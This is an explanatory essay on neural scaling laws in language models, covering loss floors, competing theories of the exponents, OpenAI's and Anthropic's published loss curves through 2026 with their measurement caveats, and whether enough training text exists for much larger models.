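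The Pythia models, a family of open models from EleutherAI all trained on about 300 billion tokens, provide a real example. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, fitted a power law with no floor to six of them and got an exponent of 0.083. They left out a seventh model, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the line. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, then fitted the same six losses with a floor. The exponent nearly doubled, and the mean squared error fell to little more than a tenth of its previous value. Six points are few for a formula with three constants, so the new exponent is uncertain. But we should expect the exponent to rise, because a positive floor always makes a straight-line fit too shallow.

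The same problem arises within a single training run. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), the losses of eight Pythia models level off at different positive floors as training continues, and larger models have lower floors. A floor that depends on the size of the model can't be the irreducible loss of the text. Similarly, the floor in a fit across model sizes includes the loss from limited text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large network trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.95, and more text could remove 0.13 of that.

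Forecasts for a network ten times larger than GPT-3 depend heavily on whether the formula includes a floor. Suppose the network has 1.75 trillion parameters and trains on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula, which has no floor, predicts a loss 6% lower than GPT-3's. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which has one, predicts a loss less than 2% lower, 1.98 instead of 2.01. If the training text also grows tenfold, the Chinchilla formula predicts 1.90.

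Subtracting the floor to see whether the rest is straight requires a very accurate estimate of the floor. Using 1.77 as the floor in the table raises the excess loss by only 3% at 10 million parameters but by 70% at 100 billion, which makes a straight line seem to flatten. Using 1.87 makes the excess loss negative at a trillion parameters.

*Skaling* (2026) reports that the usual fits estimate the loss floor poorly because the other constants shift to compensate for an error in it. It instead compares pairs of runs in which one had at least as much compute and text as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the floor they share, so researchers can fit the other constants without it. On two datasets, this method reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors, especially at the edges of the measured range.

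### Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues calculated the scale at which their laws would fail because their two rules for training text conflict. Under their best split of a compute budget C, the amount of text grows only as C^0.27. But the text needed to avoid overfitting grows as N^0.74, where N is network size, which is C^0.54 at the best network size. The text supplied therefore falls further behind the text needed, and at some point a network would overfit even if it never trained on the same passage twice.

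Their law for training text then implies that the loss can't go below (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, however large the network is. Because D grows so slowly, this limit falls only as about C^−0.03, while their compute law has the loss falling as C^−0.050. The two straight lines have different slopes, so they must cross. The table follows both lines using Kaplan and colleagues' published constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best network size | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the text law allows |
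|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 8.6 × 10²¹ | 37 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.1 trillion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 31 trillion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The lines for the compute law and the text law meet at about a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss 0.15 lower than the text law permits, so at least one of the laws must fail by that point. On a plot, the loss would follow the steeper compute line down to the crossing and then bend onto the shallower text line.

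Kaplan and colleagues warned that their estimate of where the crossing falls could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They give two versions of the formula for training text, which differ by a factor of about two, and using the other one moves the crossing to ten times as much compute. They also thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away. Yet GPT-3, published later the same year, used more than a third of the compute in the third row, and a network ten times its size would have been past the crossing.

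They conjectured that if a network can't grow past the size at the crossing without needing text at a different rate, it may have already extracted all the reliable information in the text. In that case, 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, and the curve would level off at or before the crossing. To show that the crossing might matter even if the curve flattened earlier, they imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage, which would raise every loss by a constant but leave the crossing at the same size and compute.

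Hoffmann and colleagues' results largely removed the contradiction. If training text grows as C^0.50, the limit set by text falls as C^−0.0475, almost parallel to the compute law, and the two lines don't meet at any scale anyone could build. The Chinchilla formula avoids the problem because it adds the loss from limited text to the total, so its predicted loss can't fall below what the text allows. The corner at a trillion parameters came from the 2020 advice about how to allocate compute, and a developer who followed that advice might still have reached it.

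The conjecture about the irreducible loss has no comparable support. The figure of 1.7 is close to the estimate of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, but the two groups used different text and tokenizers, and the later refit raised that estimate to 1.82.

### Breaks in the slope

Some curves do change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that consist of several power laws joined end to end. With a single join, or break, it is

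y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1 ÷ f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as parameters or training text, y is the loss or an error rate, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d. Far below d, the last factor is almost 1, so the excess over a falls with slope c₀. Far above d, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and the factor becomes (x ÷ d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper after the break, and a negative c₁ makes it shallower. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, with a small f giving a sharp corner.

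Almost any complete loss curve should have one bend near its start. With very little training text, a network can only make a best guess. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a plateau at this stage, followed by the power law and then the floor. The fitted exponent applies only to the power-law stretch. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also notes that many measured curves start flat, and that the simplest formulas can't reproduce the bend that follows.

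A formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone means little. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted their formula to smaller runs and checked its predictions for larger ones. Across 20 language tasks, its predictions were the most accurate of the five formulas tested 75% of the time.

Five of those 20 curves show the loss of language models as training text grows, and for them the breaks matter less. A power law with no floor mispredicted the loss of the larger runs by about 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a floor cut the error by a factor of roughly 10 to 22. The broken law had a smaller error than the power law with a floor in four of the five cases, but by less than half each time. Most of the bending in these curves evidently came from the floor.

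Narrower tasks can have very sharp breaks. Caballero and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each amount. The test loss began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. To test whether noise was the obstacle, they generated noiseless data from their fitted formula, and they still needed points up to 415 examples, almost at the break, to predict the rest.

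The formula explains why a sharp break is hard to detect in advance. With f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, the term (x ÷ d)^(1 ÷ f) is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, halfway to the break. The excess then differs from an unbroken power law by about 0.01%, which no realistic measurement would detect. With f = 1, the same term is 0.5 and the coming change is easy to see.

Caballero and colleagues conclude that no one can currently extrapolate past a sharp break well beyond the available data. Even if the loss follows a straight line up to the size of GPT-3, it could still bend, for better or worse, before ten times that size. But that doesn't make a break in the overall loss likely, because a language model's loss averages over a huge number of predictions, whereas addition is one skill. Sudden changes at different sizes would tend to blur together in the average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized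 Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split the loss into groups of examples and found such changes, which the average had hidden.

### The shape of the data

Whether to expect the loss curve to bend depends on why loss follows a power law, and researchers have proposed several incompatible explanations. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric one. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but faces differ in far fewer independent ways, such as pose and lighting. Such data lie on a surface, or manifold, with some number of dimensions d.

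Roughly speaking, a larger network can divide this surface into smaller patches. If N parameters give about N patches, the width of each patch shrinks as N^(−1÷d). The error of a simple approximation within a patch is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4÷d). Improvement is therefore slower when the data have more dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would imply only 11 or 12, so the estimate changes nearly fivefold depending on how the floor is treated.

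Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea on networks that learned to imitate random networks, where they could vary d and measure the exponent separately. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the argument to the amount of training data. It reports that merging classes of images into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, as expected if the exponent depends on the images and very little on the task.

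Under this theory, the line would bend only towards the floor as long as the dimension stays the same. The theory is less convincing for language than for images. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues suppose instead that predicting text takes an enormous number of separate pieces of knowledge and skills, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact, and another the ability to continue a numbered list. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α + 1).

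A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on tokens that need the others. Adding up the shares of the missing skills gives an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls with exponent α as the network grows. If every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, rare skills need much more text, and the exponent for training text is α ÷ (α + 1).

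To test whether the mechanism could work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to decide whether the sum of three particular binary digits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, and different subtasks at different network sizes, but the average loss fell as a smooth power law.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens that Pythia models suddenly learned to predict at a particular size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, so each token would have to depend on several skills. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that the smallest Pythia model seemed to predict by similar means. The sizes of these groups fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, against an expected −1.08. The expected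 slope was based on an exponent fitted without a floor on the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues' fit nearly doubles that exponent, which would make the expected slope about −1.16. This is closer to the measured slope, but the measurement is too rough to choose between the two.

The exponent for training text is a clearer problem for the skills model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The corrected Chinchilla constants show a similar mismatch. Under the skills model, an exponent of 0.348 for parameters implies 0.26 for text, but the fitted value is 0.37. The alternative "domino" model in *Physics of Skill Learning*, in which the two exponents are equal, agrees better with published results. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces.

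If the theory is right, the slope should change wherever the frequencies of skills depart from the power law. If the usefulness of successive skills declined more slowly beyond some point, each new skill would remove a smaller share of the remaining loss, and the curve would become shallower. Running out of new text would also bend the curve. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated text, which supplies no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unique text is available.

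### Deriving the exponent from language itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the exponent for training text from measurements of the text. It starts with how far back a model can usefully look when it predicts a token. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise of about 1/√D hides any weaker link. Setting the link's strength equal to the noise gives the greatest distance at which a model can detect the link, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).

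Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The improvement still available beyond a distance of n shrinks as n^(−γ). Combining the two relations gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ ÷ 2β)

If β were 1, for example, ten times as much text would let the model use context 3.2 times as long. With γ = 0.325, the value Cagnetta and colleagues measured on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, the excess loss would fall by 31%.

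Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, then trained two styles of transformer from scratch on increasing amounts of each. The exponents agreed well with the calculated ones over the range they tried, and they adjusted no constants to fit. This is the most demanding test that any of these theories has passed on real text. It isn't fully independent of the networks, because counting every long sequence of tokens is infeasible, so they estimated γ from the losses of a trained model. Both collections are also far smaller than the training text of a large model, and the theory does not cover the exponent for parameters.

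The calculation predicts one bend. Every model has a maximum input length, and once the useful distance reaches that length, more text can't extend the distance. The loss then flattens until the developer allows longer inputs. The slope could also change if links between tokens weakened at a different rate over long distances, for example beyond the length of a typical document. The calculation would have to use the new rate from there on.

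The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

The skills theory and the derivation from language both trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They created a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by some 50,000 links, generated sequences by moving from point to point at random, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the graph nor the sequences had any power-law structure. The loss still fell towards a floor as a power law, which fit with a squared error 7 to 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

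They then moved towards real language in stages. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 on text from a one-layer transformer and 0.50 on text from a two-layer transformer. A power law in the loss may therefore not require power laws in the data, but the kind of text can still affect the exponent.

Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that such effects are secondary for today's language models. Building on Liu's earlier theory, they hold that the way transformers work fixes the exponents for parameters and text at one third, so better text or a better design would lower the whole line without changing its slope. They found that this version of the formula fits the Chinchilla models and another family, Farseer, well, though they left out Chinchilla runs with too little training text. On their view, ten times the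 compute, well divided between parameters and text, removes about 32% of the excess loss, and the line bends only as it approaches the floor.

One result from Barkeshli and colleagues may count against this view. On web text, they measured an exponent for parameters of 0.35 with the standard training setup, but about 0.5 with a different scheme for scaling the starting values and learning rates as networks grow wider. They call the evidence preliminary, and the networks had only two or four layers. If the result holds at larger sizes, changing the training method could make the curve steeper.

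None of these theories gives a reason for the slope to change at a trillion parameters. They differ most on what happens when a developer runs out of new text. In the skills theory, repeating old text can't teach rare skills missing from it, so the loss should level off. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps is the more basic limit, and that more steps on reused text may keep lowering the loss if the text is good and varied enough.

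## Is the loss of the newest models still falling?

No theory of scaling gives a particular size at which the loss curve should bend, so only measurements on large models can show whether it has. Companies rarely publish these measurements. The few available show OpenAI's losses falling steeply in 2026, after almost three years of little change. OpenAI plotted these losses against dates instead of parameters or compute, so they are weaker evidence about the benefit of size.

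### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss before the model had finished training, and described the method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. It trained smaller networks in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run. It measured loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training text. GPT-4's final loss came very close to the curve.

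The corrected Chinchilla formula shows roughly how demanding this test was. When parameters and text grow in balance, the excess loss falls in proportion to C^−0.18, so 10,000 times the compute leaves 19% of it. If improvement had stopped at a tenth of GPT-4's compute, 29% would have remained, and the forecast would have been far off. If the slope had only halved over the last factor of ten, 24% would have remained, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary error in the fit. The forecast's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the loss did not level off before reaching GPT-4's compute, but weaker evidence that the slope stayed exactly the same.

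OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't infer from the result how a network of 1.75 trillion parameters would perform.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

By the end of 2024, many people in the industry suspected that larger training runs were no longer making models much better. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept releasing surprisingly good smaller models that year, but no dramatically better large model. Google had not replaced its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for more than a year. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of a new family, by the end of 2024, and then removed that date from its website.

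Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's internal expectations and that Opus was behind schedule. The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI intended as GPT-4's successor, was better than earlier models but improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power was growing while the internet's supply of text was not. He did not present a loss curve that had levelled off.

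The replies offered just as little data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted in November that "there is no wall." SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave a fuller answer, recounted by Understanding AI. The firm said Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, and that the model had performed well and scaled as it should. It said Anthropic had kept the model in-house, using it to generate training text for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning.

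The prices make this account plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that sells for a fifth of the price, it has little reason to release the large one. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion in the same way.

The two sides may not have disagreed about the loss. The newspapers were comparing the quality of nearly finished products with expectations that nobody outside the companies knew, while "scaled as it should" seems to mean that the loss followed the forecast curve. A run can match that curve and still disappoint, because the predicted gains are small. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss from 1.98 to 1.93, less than 3%. Nobody published a loss for Orion or Opus at the time, so neither account could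 be checked.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the company's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. If he was right, GPT-4.5 was about the closest anyone has come to a public test of scale, because OpenAI had not also trained it to reason at length before answering.

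GPT-4.5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 71.4% of a set of difficult science questions (GPQA), while GPT-4o answered 53.6%. On problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition (AIME), GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on AIME. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's.

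GPT-4.5 therefore looked like poor value beside reasoning models. But this judgement weighed test scores against price, and didn't show whether the loss was still falling. OpenAI didn't publish the loss for another 21 months.

### OpenAI's series

In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards to support a proposal that developers agree on levels of loss that none would go below until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

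The main text of OpenAI's article gives figures for only three models. The table adds figures that others have reported from the chart, and a model that Microsoft measured on the same code.

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | thezvi, from the chart |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0.82 | Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, by comparison |
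| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | Mustafa Suleyman |
| An OpenAI model, unnamed | about 0.76 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 | far below GPT-5.2 | thezvi, from the chart |
| An internal OpenAI model | below GPT-6.2 | thezvi, from the chart |

The model at 0.76 may well be GPT-6.2, the newest named model on the chart, but the main text doesn't identify it. OpenAI mentions it because it began to produce important mathematical results.

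These differences are more significant than they look because each loss is an average over every token, including the many that any model finds easy. At a loss of 0.99, the average probability given to the right token is 37% (using the geometric mean). It is 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. Ignoring changes of tokenizer, a model with a loss of 0.76 could compress the same code into 16% fewer bits than GPT-4 and 23% fewer than GPT-3.5.

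Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

The factor of seven compares the steep fall of 2026 with the average of an early drop and a long pause. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, depending on when in 2022 it begins. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, and OpenAI released those two models no more than about fifteen months apart. So almost the whole decline in the slow period came at its start, at a pace of at least 0.06 a year, and the loss then hardly moved for nearly three years. The fall of 2026 is still the fastest sustained one in the series.

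GPT-4.5 seems to have been an exception to the pause. thezvi writes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 "also score similarly", and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The first remark is ambiguous, but it most likely means that GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came after the improvement resumed. The blogger also describes GPT-4.5's size as the one exception during a period when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. On this reading, the loss fell the one time OpenAI released a much larger network between 2023 and 2025, and rose again when the company went back to smaller ones. GPT-4.5 would then be a modest success for the scaling laws, even though it was a commercial disappointment.

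Raschka takes the whole series as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau. That seems right for OpenAI's best models in 2026, provided the measurements are sound.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

Suleyman's figure of 0.819 is useful because it comes from another company's network. In the statement that thezvi quotes, he says the model, which he calls MAI-2 Base, is "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because the test set and tokenizer are the same.

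MAI-Base-2 is also one of the few models in the table whose size is public. It is more than ten times larger than GPT-3 by total parameters, but not by active parameters. We can't tell from its loss how much the extra size helped, because OpenAI's series starts at GPT-3.5, and GPT-3's loss on code would be a poor baseline anyway.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in an article by Kaplan, its chief science officer. The article shows the curve beside one for OpenAI's models, and loss falls over time in both. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

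This second series comes from a competitor of OpenAI, so the decline is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's methods. The heights of the two curves show whose models predict better only if both companies measured loss on the same text and adjusted for any difference in tokenizer. Each company measured its own models, and no outside group has repeated the measurements.

### What could make the figures misleading

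Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this worry, doubts it but accepts that it is possible. The measurement could distort the series in several ways, not all in the same direction.

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is the easiest to assess. If the new tokenizer packed 5% more code into each token, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. The switch could therefore hide a real improvement during the flat years if the losses weren't corrected for it. It can't explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterward. A tokenizer change could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to one that packs less code into each token.

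thezvi also notes OpenAI's admission that the held-out set is small. A small set makes the average noisy, but probably not noisy enough to matter here. To take made-up figures, if the losses of individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the set had only 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 0.02. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is more than seven times that. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which makes the true error larger. On the other hand, every model faces the same passages, so a few unusually hard ones raise all the losses together and have less effect on the differences.

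A bigger problem is that a small set of company code may not represent much else. If OpenAI put more code into its training text, or code more like its own, the loss on this set would fall even if the models got no better at predicting anything else. Raschka gives the proportion of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves base models. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different collections of text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests instead.

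The date of the snapshot could also matter. OpenAI calls it the company's "current main evaluation dataset", so it may be much newer than GPT-4. Programmers adopt new libraries and conventions every year. The training text of a 2026 model would include public examples of the ones in a recent snapshot, but GPT-4's could not. The loss could even drop suddenly at the first model whose training text was recent enough. Microsoft's result wouldn't rule this out, because MAI-Base-2 is also new.

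A change in how the company trains its models could also distort the series. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It might still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its average loss infinite. They also ask what the measure would mean if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden words. Changes like these would most likely make a model look less capable by next-token loss than it is, so they are a poor explanation for a steep fall.

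The training mix and the date of the snapshot are the most serious of these possibilities, since both could lower the loss of recent models in particular. Measuring the loss of the same 13 models on ordinary prose, or on code written after all of them had finished training, would help a lot to settle the question. OpenAI suggests that scoring old and new models together on general text would still be informative.

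### How much of the fall came from size?

Even if every figure is accurate, a falling loss over time doesn't show that making networks larger still lowers the loss as much as before. Between 2023 and 2026, companies could add parameters, train on more and better text, improve the network's design and buy more computing power. Each of these can lower the loss, and a chart of loss by date combines their effects.

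OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power. It attributes a smaller part to the automation of research, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the fall came from research and how much from computing power, which is what matters here.

The table estimates roughly how much more compute would produce OpenAI's reductions in loss if nothing else changed. It uses the rate at which excess loss falls with compute in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The estimates depend on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows, so the floors in the table are guesses. The formula also comes from web text, and the rate for code could be different.

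| Assumed floor | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 13 times as much | 6 times as much |
| 0.6 | 41 times as much | 25 times as much |
| 0.7 | 1,100 times as much | impossible |

The last column matters because OpenAI expects further important abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range might take only a modest improvement, or it might be impossible. The floor can't explain the steep fall, however, because a curve flattens as it approaches a floor.

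Better methods can replace some or all of this compute. Patel and Han estimated how much such methods contributed between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. At the largest budget, the newer text was worth 12.0 times as much compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times as much compute over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

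At that rate, better methods alone would have had the same effect as increasing compute about ninefold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. The losses fit a floor of either 0.5 or 0.6. If the floor is 0.5, better methods account for most of the 13-fold increase in the table, and larger training runs need hardly have contributed. If it is 0.6, larger runs would still have had to contribute a factor of four or five.

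Patel and Han's estimate may not carry over to large models. They measured gains in test scores, and suspect that carefully chosen text helps small networks more because those have little capacity to waste. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If so, the effects of size and method can't be fully separated, because part of a better recipe's benefit appears only when someone uses it to build a larger network. A steady yearly gain also would not explain why the loss barely moved for nearly three years and then dropped.

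The loss may have stayed flat in those years even though the scaling laws still held, because companies were trying to make models cheaper to run. To do this, they trained smaller networks on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Patel and Han put the excess at up to 100 times for the leading models. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters to 100 times its best value, with the same compute, makes the network ten times smaller and raises the excess loss by about 35%. Getting back to the original loss takes more than five times the compute. These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply the formula far outside its measured range. A company could have increased its training compute severalfold in those years and got a model that was much cheaper to run but had the same loss, so OpenAI's chart would have shown no improvement.

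For this reason, even the chart that Raschka asks for, with training FLOP in place of dates, would not isolate the effect of size. That would also require each model's active parameters and training tokens, and some allowance for better text and design. A cleaner test would repeat what OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023, when it trained small networks by the same method as the large one and published the forecast along with the result. Because OpenAI held the method fixed and changed the scale, that single result is better evidence of how much size helps than the 13 losses that followed it.

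## Is there enough text to train much larger models?

The scaling laws assume that developers can always get more training text, but people have written only so much. Parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a larger network also needs more text. There seems to be enough text for a network ten times the size of GPT-3. Text becomes scarce at about a hundred times its size, or sooner if companies train smaller networks on extra text.

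### What a tenfold GPT-3 would need

A network of 1.75 trillion parameters needs 35 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. That ratio is approximate, and Porian and colleagues' range of 11 to 22 tokens per parameter would put the requirement between 19 and 39 trillion.

The forecast *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives figures for some large models. The compute for Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

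| | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, estimated | 13 trillion, if compute-optimal | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten times GPT-3's parameters | 35 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |

A network ten times larger than GPT-3 would need a little over twice as much training text as Llama 3 and about seven times the compute estimated for GPT-4. Companies may already be training on more text than that. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, says frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, though this is an outsider's estimate.

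### How much text people have written

Nobody has counted the text on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from the number of pages and the average amount of text on each. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines cover, and put it at 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about 4 bytes. Together, these central figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which draws each quantity from its whole range, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

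They also estimated the amount of text by counting internet users instead of web pages. User statistics from the large platforms suggested that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Scaling this by the number of internet users in each year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages.

Much of this text is not useful for training. From published filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens from the central estimate for the indexed web. A model ten times larger than GPT-3 would need between about a sixth and just over two thirds of those tokens. Common Crawl alone has 130 trillion tokens before filtering, so it might not have enough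 afterward.

Villalobos and colleagues then allowed for training on the same text more than once, which they thought could increase the filtered text up to fivefold, giving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. That would be enough to train a compute-optimal network of 20 trillion parameters, over a hundred times the size of GPT-3, using about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 35 trillion in late 2025 and 400 trillion in 2028. The forecast's median date is also 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If companies train on five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the date comes about a year earlier.

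*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier version of this forecast, in which high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised version draws on newer findings that well-filtered web pages can be better training text than books and other hand-picked sources, which makes far more of the web usable. The date could change again if researchers revise their view of what counts as good text.

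The supply of new text is growing too slowly to close the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% each year, while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. If the added compute is split evenly between model size and text, four times the compute requires twice the text.

Most languages already have too little text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, one standard web collection has only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as other areas where text is scarce.

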